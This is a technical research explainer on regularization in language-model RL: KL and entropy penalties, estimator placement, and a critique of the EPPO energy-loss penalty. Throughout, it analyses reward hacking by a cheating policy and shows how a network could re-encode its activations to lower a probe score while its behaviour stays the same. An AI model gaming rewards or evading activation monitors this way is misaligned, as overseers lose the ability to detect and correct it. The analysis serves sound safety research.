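Designers can restore the pressure on activations without differentiating anything, by selecting networks on their penalised reward. Suppose ten checkpoints all write a every time, but random drift has spread their probe scores around a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. All ten earn the same r, so the checkpoint with the highest r − λc is the one with the lowest probe score, which averages about 0.42 if the scores are normally distributed. If each new round starts from the winner and the drift continues at the same rate, four rounds bring the score down to about 0.19. The same applies to choosing between random seeds or training settings.

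Evolution strategies turn this kind of selection into a training method. They add random noise to the weights, measure the reward of each altered network, and move the weights towards the alterations that earned higher reward. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, this maximises the average reward of the altered networks without backpropagation. If the reward included a live score, this training would push on the encoding as well as the policy.

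In the two-response example, suppose the model always writes a and e is 0.2. Under detached reinforcement learning, every response is the same and receives the same reward, so there is nothing to compare. An evolution strategy might try e = 0.1 and e = 0.3, which give rewards of 0.75 and 0.85, and would then increase e. So training can push on the activations even without a gradient through the probe. Whether it does depends on whether it ever compares different activations for the same text.

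Most reinforcement learning on language models varies the responses instead of the weights, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching over billions of parameters. A detached penalty may behave differently if a designer switches to such a method.

### Internal states as sampled actions

Some models sample their internal states as well as their text, and a detached penalty then acts on those states directly. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason this way. At each reasoning step, an ordinary model chooses one token and feeds its embedding (the list of numbers representing it) back into the network. Their models instead feed back a probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings, with random noise added. The noise varies the internal states, so reinforcement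 learning can reinforce those that lead to correct answers.

If m is the state before the noise, s is the state after it, and σ is the size of the noise, the log-probability of s is

log π(s) = −|s − m|² / 2σ² + constant

The network's weights determine m, so the score-function part can now move an internal state.

Suppose the state s is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean m = 2 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the penalty is s. Two samples give s = 1.5 and s = 2.5, with rewards of −1.5 and −2.5. Subtracting the average reward leaves +0.5 and −0.5. The gradient of log π with respect to m is (s − m)/σ², which is −2 for the lower sample and +2 for the higher one. Multiplying each gradient by its centered reward gives −1 in both cases, so the update lowers m. Differentiating the penalty directly would also give −1, so detaching it doesn't reduce the pressure on the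 activation here.

The sampled estimate would be much noisier in a real model. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function method often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, and an embedding has thousands. The pressure also acts only on the sampled state. If a probe reads a later layer, the reward favours input states that lead to low scores there, but it does not directly change how the later layers process a given input.

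Butt and colleagues based the reward only on the final answer, so their training did not penalize the internal states. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds a reward for the coherence of the hidden reasoning steps, which a decoder first translates into text. This reward depends on the internal states the model reasons through. If training samples those states, even a detached version of the reward will make some of them more likely than others.

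## How do KL and entropy regularizers differ from activation terms?

The KL penalties and entropy bonuses that often accompany an activation term also change the optimal policy. But they depend only on the policy's output probabilities, so any two networks with the same policy receive the same penalty or bonus. We can therefore work out exactly where these terms move the optimum.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

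For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With a penalty of weight β, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

To find its maximum, define a new policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

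J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero at π\* and negative everywhere else, so π\* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, which also implies that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π\*.

The formula is easier to interpret as a statement about odds. For any two responses a and b,

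π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, if one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the optimal policy favors it by about 2.7 times the odds it had under the reference policy. The optimal policy gives some probability to every response that has any under the reference policy, and none to the rest, however high their reward.

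The same result holds if we treat each token as an action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, with no discounting, a penalty on every token's divergence equals one penalty on the whole response, because the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends uniqueness to multi-step decision processes, for any strongly convex penalty on the policy. In all these results, more than one set of weights can implement the unique optimal policy.

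### Entropy as a special case

The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), which is largest when every response is equally likely. If there are N possible responses and u is the policy that gives each a probability of 1/N, then

KL(π‖u) = log N − H(π)

An entropy bonus of weight α is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/α).

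This optimum depends on how many responses are possible. Suppose one response earns 1 and a million useless ones earn 0. The optimal policy writes the good response 99.8% of the time at α = 0.05, but only 2.2% at α = 0.1, because the million alternatives together outweigh it. A language model can write far more than a million useless texts, but a KL penalty avoids this problem if the reference model rarely writes them.

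*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the relationship in the other direction:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y)

A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an ordinary reward of β log π_ref(y). A fixed network computes that reward from the text, as in a frozen reading, but the reward comes from the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden layers.

### The three responses again

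In the earlier example, a plain honest program A had a task reward of 1.0 and a probe score of 0.1, a better honest program B had 1.1 and 0.6, and a cheating program H had 1.2 and 0.5. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and H with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the regularizer has a weight of 0.5.

For the KL penalty, we multiply each reference probability by exp(r/0.5):

- A: 0.6 × e^2.0 = 4.43
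- B: 0.3 × e^2.2 = 2.71
- H: 0.1 × e^2.4 = 1.10

Dividing by the total of 8.24 gives about 54%, 33% and 13%. The other rows of the table follow the same way. The last column uses the intended rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.

| | A | B | H | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.93 |
| Task reward alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| With an entropy bonus | 27% | 33% | 40% | 0.63 |
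| With a KL penalty | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.90 |
| With a KL penalty and a frozen activation term at λ = 0.5 | 65% | 24% | 11% | 0.92 |

The KL penalty accounts for most of the reduction in cheating because the reference policy rarely cheats, and the activation term adds little. At λ = 0.5, A and H have the same penalised reward, 0.95, so their odds stay at the reference value of six to one. Both regularized policies cheat more often than the reference because the task reward is still higher for cheating.

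With a KL penalty, raising λ smoothly lowers the odds of H against A, by a factor of exp(−0.4λ/β), so there is no longer a threshold at which the cheat disappears. At λ = 4, the policy writes H about 1% of the time, but it also writes B only 1.1% of the time, because the probe gives B a higher score than H.

Only the ratio λ/β matters for how much the activation term changes the odds. We can also fold the term into the reference policy, since

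π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y))/β ) = [ π_ref(y) exp(−λc(y)/β) ] exp( r(y)/β )

Normalising the bracket gives a new reference policy of 71%, 21% and 8%. Training with the KL penalty and the frozen probe therefore has the same optimum as training without the probe and with the KL penalty measured from this new reference. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) proves more generally that a suitable change of reward compensates exactly for any change of reference policy.

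### How the regularizers move the optimum

Neither regularizer is a form of potential-based shaping. To preserve the optimal policies of every task, an addition to the reward must leave every policy optimal when the task reward is always zero. In that case, however, the only optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy, and the only one under an entropy bonus is the uniform policy.

The designers know in advance which policy each regularizer favours, but that policy need not be a good one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against faulty checkers, points out that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. In the example, the KL optimum would be the same if H were the program the designers wanted and A were the cheat, whereas a probe is at least meant to distinguish the two.

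The effect of a regularizer fades as its weight shrinks. The KL optimum in the example changes as follows:

| β | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

The odds of B against H are 3 exp(−0.1/β), which shrink very quickly as β approaches zero. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the error from an entropy bonus falls exponentially in the inverse of the bonus's weight, at a rate that depends on the problem.

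Even as its weight goes to zero, a regularizer determines how the optimal policy breaks ties. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that as the entropy weight goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches choosing the best actions with equal probability. With a vanishing KL penalty, it chooses them in proportion to their reference probabilities. A and H tie under the frozen activation term at λ = 0.5, so a vanishing entropy bonus would lead to 50% cheating and a vanishing KL penalty to 14%.

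The effect of a frozen activation term also vanishes as λ goes to zero, apart from breaking ties. A live term's effect may not vanish, because if its score has no lower limit, no optimal policy exists at any positive λ.

Some training runs periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which also weakens the KL penalty without changing β. If each round trains to the optimum, the first round produces a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second round produces one proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β), and after k rounds the exponent is kr/β. This is the optimum for the original reference with a weight of β/k. In the example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the share of cheating from 13% to 34%.

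### Shaping still works, but rescaling does not

Potential-based shaping leaves the regularized optima unchanged. For a model that writes one response, it adds the same number, −Φ(x), to the reward of every response. This multiplies each exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor, exp(−Φ(x)/β), which cancels. Subtracting 0.5 from all three rewards in the example still gives probabilities of 54%, 33% and 13%.

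Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in multi-step processes with an entropy bonus. They use the soft Q-function, which measures the value of an action when later entropy bonuses count towards the return. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the soft Q-value of every action in state s, and the optimal probabilities depend only on differences between those values. Adamczyk and colleagues extended the result to a KL penalty towards any reference policy that gives every action some probability.

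With a KL or entropy regularizer, any frozen term that scores two possible responses differently changes the optimal policy, because the odds between those responses depend on the exact difference in reward, not just on which reward is larger. For example, the frozen probe at λ = 0.1 leaves H as the best of the three responses when there is no regularizer, but with the KL penalty it lowers the probability of H from 13.4% to 12.9%.

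The scale of the reward matters for the same reason. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal without regularization. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, doubling changes the example's optimum to 47%, 35% and 18%, as halving β would. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which the optimal policy becomes less random as rewards are scaled up. Designers who rescale a task reward when they add an activation term therefore also change the strength of the KL penalty.

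### Why a KL estimate can be detached

The KL penalty resembles a live activation term in one respect: the log-ratio log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] for a given response changes as the weights change. Its gradient therefore has both a score-function part and a direct part. Since π_ref is fixed, the direct part is

E[ ∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_ref(y) ] = E[ ∇log π_θ(y) ] = 0

by the identity behind baselines. Detaching the log-ratio and adding it to the reward therefore gives the correct gradient on average. A live activation score has no such identity, so detaching it removes a part of the gradient that is usually not zero.

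KL penalties and entropy bonuses belong to a wider class of objectives that Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) studied in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. These objectives are concave functions of how often an agent takes each action in each state. Unlike an ordinary reward, such a function can have a mixture of responses as its only optimum. The usual policy gradient formula doesn't cover the whole class, but it still works for the KL penalty, because the derivative of π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] with respect to π(y) is the log-ratio plus 1, and the 1 acts as a baseline. A live activation term falls outside this class, because networks that take the same actions equally often can have different activations.

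### Estimating KL in the reward and in the loss

Training code can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio itself. Many programmers prefer another estimate, K3:

K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

It has the same average as K1, because π_ref(y)/π(y) averages 1 under π, and it is usually less noisy. But two estimates with the same average can have very different gradients.

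Suppose a model writes response a with probability 0.8 and response b with probability 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. Raising the log-odds of a by a small amount raises the true divergence at a rate of 0.22. Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive rate pulls the policy back towards the reference. The average gradients are:

| Estimate | In the reward (detached) | In the loss (direct part only) |
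|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| K3 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

If the penalty is used in only one place, only K1 in the reward gives the correct value. K1 in the loss has no effect on average. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference, because K3 is largest for responses that the policy produces much less often than the reference does, and penalising them makes them rarer still. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, which is also correct.

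Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified the errors in the loss column. They showed that K3 in the loss follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. The reference itself minimises both divergences, but once there is a task reward, the swapped penalty has a different optimum:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (μ − r(y))

Here μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, this gives 54%, 33% and 14%, almost the same as the intended optimum. At β = 0.1, it gives 27%, 25% and 48%, so the model would cheat 48% of the time instead of 34%.

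Their experiments show a similar contrast between small and large divergences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems stayed close to its reference, and K3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Accounting for each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens helped further. Code that treats every token's penalty separately leaves out this effect.

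In December 2025, Shah and colleagues compared all four placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with KL weights from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every weight, and K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better final results. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvements were about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%.

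The correct gradient may not fully explain these gains. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and divergence during training, and neither explained the difference in performance. They generally got better results with smaller KL weights, and on a code-reasoning task the best run had no KL penalty. The experiments therefore favour putting K1 in the reward when a KL penalty is used, but they don't establish that using one is worthwhile.

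These gradient results assume that the responses come from the current policy. In many large runs, they come from versions of the model that are several updates old, which biases all four placements. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised such runs, including some that were unstable without a KL penalty.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about K1 and K3 in the loss. It also confirms Tang and Munos's finding that differentiating K2, half the squared log-ratio, in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, still put K3 in the loss as of November 2026, and recommends moving the KL term to the reward.

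The advice to move a KL estimate from the loss to the reward doesn't carry over to activation terms. The move corrects the gradient of the KL estimate, but with a live probe score it replaces one incomplete gradient with another. A programmer may still want to make the move, because it discards the part of the gradient that pushes on the activations.

### What a KL penalty cannot detect

A re-encoding keeps the output probabilities the same, so it leaves every log-ratio unchanged. If the network's policy matched the reference before the re-encoding, its KL divergence is still zero afterwards. A KL penalty therefore doesn't discourage the re-encoding, however large its weight.

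The rotation in the earlier example lowered a cheating network's average probe score from 4 to −3. At λ = 0.5, this raises the penalised reward by 3.5 but doesn't change the KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The unchanged entropy bonus is relevant to whether penalising a hidden state's energy loss can be a form of entropy regularization.

In the earlier example with separate weights for the policy and the encoding, a differentiated activation penalty had a gradient of 0.25 for the encoding weight e, so it changed e. The KL penalty's gradient for e is zero, so it neither causes nor resists that change.

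A KL penalty might still slow re-encoding during training. If an update rotates some of a transformer's matrices but not the ones that should compensate, the output probabilities change and the penalty grows. The penalty would then discourage partial re-encodings but not exact ones. How much this matters depends on the path training takes, which we can't infer from the optimum.

### How far can a score move under a KL limit?

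For a frozen score, a limit on KL does limit how far the average can move. If the score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

| E_π[c] − E_ref[c] | ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref) / 2 )

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. In the three-response example, the KL optimum has a divergence of about 0.0098 from the reference, so the average score can differ by at most 0.07. It actually rises from 0.29 to 0.32.

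The raw output of a linear probe has no fixed range, but a similar bound holds if extreme scores are rare enough under the reference policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives such bounds for rewards, and they also apply to any other fixed score. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise by at most σ√(2 KL) above its value under the reference policy. With σ = 2 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the maximum rise is 0.4.

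The limit applies to improvements too. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that average true reward can rise above the reference policy's by at most order √KL. Suppose the reference policy cheats half the time. A KL limit of 0.02 allows the cheating rate to change by at most 10 percentage points, so the trained policy must still cheat at least 40% of the time, whatever the probe penalises.

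For long responses, the bound is often too loose to be useful, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.02 per token, a 500-token response has a total divergence of 10, and the bound allows a change of 2.2 in a score that can change by at most 1.

A KL weight also implies a limit on the divergence. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the regularized objective as the reference, so β KL can't exceed its gain in average reward. If the rewards span a range R, Pinsker's inequality limits that gain to R√(KL/2). Combining the two gives

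√(KL/2) ≤ R/(2β)

so a frozen score between 0 and 1 can move by at most R/(2β). With R = 1, β must be above 0.5 for this to rule anything out. Tang and Munos used a weight of 0.001 in the Llama experiment, where the formula gives a limit of 500. At weights like that, the penalty may keep the policy close to the reference in practice, but this argument provides no guarantee.

A live score can change in two ways. Let c_0 be the score that the reference network computes and c_θ the score that the trained network computes. The total change in the average is

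E_π[c_θ] − E_ref[c_0] = ( E_π[c_θ] − E_ref[c_θ] ) + E_ref[ c_θ − c_0 ]

The first part compares two policies using the same score, so the KL bound applies to it. A KL limit doesn't restrict the second part, which compares two networks' scores on the same text. In the rotation example, the policy doesn't change, so the whole drop of 7 comes from the second part.

### The terms compared

In the table, the activation terms are the penalties −λc(h), and the shaping term uses a fixed potential that is zero at the end of every response.

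| Term | What it depends on | Is the optimal policy unique? | Effect on the optimum | Does re-encoding change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The text so far | Only if it was unique before | None | No |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities of the policy and the reference | Yes | Pulls it towards the reference, less so as β shrinks | No |
| Entropy bonus | Output probabilities of the policy | Yes | Pulls it towards the uniform policy, less so as α shrinks | No |
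| Frozen activation term | The prompt and the finished response | Not if responses tie; yes if combined with a KL penalty or entropy bonus | Favours responses with low scores | No |
| Live activation term | The weights, through the activations | Not in general, and there may be no optimum | Favours policies with a low representational cost | Yes |

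## Is penalising a hidden state's energy loss a form of entropy regularization?

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, added a live activation term to the reward and interpreted it as a kind of entropy regularization. A live term can change while the policy stays the same, so this interpretation depends on a link between the penalised activations and the entropy of the output.

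They measure a hidden state by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, which they call its energy. The energy loss of a layer is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

averaged over the tokens of the response. If a layer turns (3, −4) into (1, −2), the energy falls from 7 to 3 and the energy loss is 4. If the layer adds energy, the loss is negative.

Miao and colleagues trained language models against a reward model learned from human preferences, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size of each policy update. Energy loss in the final layer rose during training, mostly because the layer's output shrank. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they were off-topic, needlessly cautious or repetitive, and energy loss rose most on those responses. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 97.5% of 200 dialogue responses.

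### The EPPO algorithm

Their method, EPPO (energy loss-aware PPO), penalises any change in the final layer's energy loss:

r − η|ΔE_SFT − ΔE_RLHF|

Here r is the reward model's score. SFT refers to the starting model, which has had only supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF refers to the model in training. The weight η corresponds to λ.

Before training, the researchers compute and store the starting model's energy loss for each prompt. During training, the current model writes a response, and the algorithm computes the energy loss on that response. It then reduces the reward model's score by η times the distance between this loss and the stored value, and passes the result to PPO as the reward. The penalty is therefore computed from the current model's activations, but no gradient flows through it. The objective has no KL penalty.

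The stored value is recorded before the model writes the response being penalised, so it can't come from that response. The two readings therefore differ in both the text and the network that processes it. As with any live score, the total change is the sum of the change from the text and the change from the encoding. The penalty depends only on this sum, so a change of +1 from the text and −1 from the encoding would cancel out.

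Drift in the encoding can also change which text the penalty favours. Suppose the starting network's energy losses on three possible responses are 1, 2 and 3, and the stored value is 2. The penalty favours the second response. If training then raises all three losses by 1, the penalty favours the first response, whose loss is now 2.

Re-encoding the hidden states can by itself change the energy loss. If the final layer receives a state with energy 9 and outputs one with energy 10, its energy loss is −1. Doubling the whole residual stream makes the loss −2 but leaves the token probabilities the same, because the network normalises the final hidden state before computing them, as in the formula in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025). Rotating a state can also change its L1 norm. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0), for example, reduces its energy from 7 to 5.

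### How well did EPPO work?

Miao and colleagues tested EPPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two tasks, general dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of other methods, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. Against PPO with a KL penalty, EPPO's percentages of wins, ties and losses were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
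|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49 / 29 / 22 | 56 / 23 / 21 | 41 / 33 / 26 | 55 / 28 / 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 36 / 26 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 41 / 38 / 21 | 49 / 30 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59 / 29 / 12 | 46 / 31 / 23 | 47 / 36 / 17 | 51 / 34 / 15 |

AlpacaFarm is a set of instructions from outside the training data. EPPO won more often than it lost in all 16 comparisons, although Mistral's result on harmlessness was nearly even.

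Two human experts, who didn't know which method had produced each response, gave similar verdicts on Llama3-8B. EPPO's results were 49/32/19 on AlpacaFarm and 51/29/20 on summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also preferred EPPO on both.

A badly chosen KL weight could have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it on Llama3-8B with five weights:

| KL weight | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
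| 0.0001 | 65 / 19 / 16 | 64 / 23 / 13 |
| 0.001 | 56 / 27 / 17 | 63 / 22 / 15 |
| 0.01 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 61 / 23 / 16 |
| 0.1 | 58 / 24 / 18 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| 0.5 | 60 / 23 / 17 | 63 / 23 / 14 |

The KL penalty did best with a weight of 0.01 on dialogue and 0.1 on summaries, and the main comparison used those results. Both weights are inside the tested range, so a much larger or smaller weight would probably not have matched EPPO. EPPO was tuned more finely, though, with η chosen from eight evenly spaced values between 5 and 40, while the KL weights were mostly a factor of ten apart.

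A simple length penalty came closer to EPPO on Llama3-8B's summaries, where EPPO's result was 46/32/22. Part of EPPO's advantage over the KL penalty there may therefore come from discouraging long summaries. The researchers did not compare EPPO with PPO plus an entropy bonus, which would have tested their interpretation most directly.

### The bound is on a variance

The argument for that interpretation is an upper bound on the entropy of the responses, H(Y):

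H(Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant, and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. Miao and colleagues first derive this bound for the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the response reveals about the prompt. They then extend it to entropy. They argue that when energy loss is below −α, increasing it lowers the bound. EPPO would then keep entropy from falling too far by preventing large increases in energy loss.

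But by this definition, α is equal to −E[ΔE]. If both averages use the same distribution of prompts and responses, then

E[(ΔE + α)²] = E[(ΔE − E[ΔE])²] = Var(ΔE)

The bound therefore depends on how much energy loss varies, so raising energy loss by the same amount everywhere does not change the bound. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the same definition and centres a bell curve on the average input energy plus α, which equals the average output energy.

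Suppose the energy losses on three equally common prompts are 1, 2 and 3, and training raises each by 5.

| | Energy losses | α | E[(ΔE + α)²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 2, 3 | −2 | 0.67 |
| After training | 6, 7, 8 | −7 | 0.67 |
| After training, with the old α | 6, 7, 8 | −2 | 25.67 |

The argument still fails if α stays at its value from before training. The average energy loss then starts exactly at the threshold −α, so a uniform rise increases the bound, whereas the interpretation requires the bound to fall.

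Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the relation reverses above the threshold, and they leave open what effect energy loss has there. But the threshold is the average energy loss, so some prompts are always above it unless all prompts have the same energy loss.

### Problems in the proof

Even as a statement about variance, the bound can fail. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to one of two equally common prompts and "no" to the other. Its final layer receives the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and passes them on unchanged. Every energy loss is 0, so the bound reduces to log √(2πσ²), which is about 0 at σ = 0.4, but the entropy of the responses is log 2, or about 0.69. The bound holds only if σ is at least about 0.8, and then it holds because of the constant alone, with no contribution from energy loss.

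Several steps in the proof cause this failure. One treats a probability density as if it could never exceed 1, but the layer is deterministic, so the density of its output given its input is infinite at one point and zero elsewhere. Another describes the hidden state with a bell curve over its energy alone, although states with equal energy can point in different directions and lead to different responses, as in the example.

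Another step replaces the variance of the output energy with the variance of the energy loss, which assumes that the energy loss always varies at least as much as the output energy. This assumption fails if, for example, the input energies are 10, 12 and 14 and the layer always removes 2. The output energies are then 8, 10 and 12, with a variance of 2.67, while the energy loss has a variance of 0. Input and output energies are likely to rise and fall together in a transformer, because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

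Re-encoding shows that repairing these steps would not be enough. The entropy of the responses depends only on the prompts and the policy. Dividing the residual stream by k leaves the policy unchanged but divides the variance of the energy loss by k². As k grows, the bound approaches log √(2πσ²). If σ is the same for every network, the bound can hold only if this constant is at least as large as the entropy of every policy the network can produce, so the energy loss adds no information.

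The appendix also gives a version of the mutual-information bound that uses the average squared energy of the layer's output. This bound falls when the output shrinks, but only because the proof replaces a variance with this larger quantity. If the output energy has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, its average square is 104. If the mean drops to 5 and the variance stays at 4, the average square drops to 29. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cited a bound of this kind in their April 2026 survey as the reason energy loss is a reliable signal of reward hacking.

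### Which entropy does the bound concern?

Miao and colleagues get from mutual information to entropy by assuming that the prompt completely determines the response. An entropy bonus rewards variety among responses to the same prompt, but under this assumption each prompt has only one response. H(Y) instead measures the variety of responses across all prompts. The yes-or-no model has H(Y) = 0.69, even though its policy has zero entropy on each prompt.

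The experiments did not satisfy this assumption, because training sampled responses at random with a temperature of 0.8. H(Y) then equals the mutual information plus the policy's entropy averaged over prompts, so a bound on the mutual information does not limit the policy's entropy.

Even a correct upper bound wouldn't prevent entropy from falling. If the policy's entropy is 0.5, raising the upper bound from 3 to 4 doesn't change it. An entropy regularizer has to reduce the reward for low-entropy policies.

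EPPO's penalty can instead favour a policy with less entropy. Suppose the encoding stays fixed, the stored value is 2, and the three responses with energy losses of 1, 2 and 3 all earn the same task reward. A policy that writes each response a third of the time has an average penalty of 2η/3. A policy that always writes the response with an energy loss of 2 has a penalty of 0, so it is the optimal policy, and it has zero entropy. An entropy bonus in place of the penalty would make the even mixture optimal. EPPO's penalty is therefore not an entropy regularizer in general, although it might still keep entropy higher in a particular training run.

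### A real link between energy and entropy

A known mechanism could have this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models, including Llama2-7B, one of the four models used to test EPPO. These neurons add to the hidden state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. The larger state makes the final normalisation divide by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between token scores and makes the model less confident.

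Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the score difference between two tokens is twice the first number's normalised value. Dividing the state (3, 0) by its root-mean-square size gives a first number of 1.41, so the model chooses the preferred token 94% of the time. If an entropy neuron changes the state to (3, 4), the normalised value falls to 0.85 and the probability to 85%. The energy rises from 3 to 7, and the entropy roughly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.43.

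*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest neurons of this type in GPT-2 Medium reduced output entropy by more than 3% but changed the prediction loss by only 0.1%.

If PPO weakens these neurons, the final layer's output shrinks and entropy falls. A penalty on energy loss could then favour keeping them active. But the output would also shrink if training scaled down the whole stream, which doesn't affect entropy. Miao and colleagues report energy loss and response quality during training, but not output entropy, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

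### What the experiments support without the theorem

The experiments support EPPO as a practical method. Across four models and two tasks, judges usually preferred EPPO's responses to those of PPO with a KL penalty, and EPPO greatly reduced the number of responses labelled as reward hacking.

Some evidence also suggests that responses with excessive energy loss are less relevant to the prompt. Miao and colleagues scored each response by the fraction by which including the prompt reduced its perplexity, a measure that is lower for more predictable text. If perplexity falls from 20 without the prompt to 5 with it, the score is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. Responses with excessive energy loss had lower scores in three models. This correlation doesn't depend on the theorem, but it doesn't show whether energy loss rises because the text changes or because the network encodes the same text differently.

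Running each saved model on both sets of responses could answer that question without further training. Suppose energy loss is 2 for the starting model on its own responses and 5 for the trained model on its own. If the starting model's energy loss on the trained model's responses is 4.8, the change in text accounts for 2.8 of the 3-point rise. If it is 2.2, the change in encoding accounts for 2.8.

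A training comparison could then test whether EPPO needs to compute energy loss live, with the model being trained. One run would use EPPO as published, and another would compute energy loss on the new responses with a frozen copy of the starting model. If both worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on changes in how the model encodes responses. Fel and colleagues used this design for their probe penalties, comparing a detached live score, a differentiated live score and a frozen one. They also tried a penalty based on a random direction in the activations, and the model learned to cheat just as it did without a penalty. A similar control for EPPO would shuffle the stored energy losses among prompts. If the shuffled version worked as well as the original, the benefit would not come from matching each prompt's own value.

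Later work gives some reason to expect a penalty computed from a frozen network to do well, though it did not test energy loss. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalised responses whose representations in a fixed reward model were far from those of the starting model's responses, relative to how much the latter varied. Changing how the policy network encodes information internally, without changing its responses, can't change this penalty. On Llama3-8B with the same reward model, the method won 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons against a KL penalty and lost 16.8%. On harmlessness, it won 32.0% and lost 26.0%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

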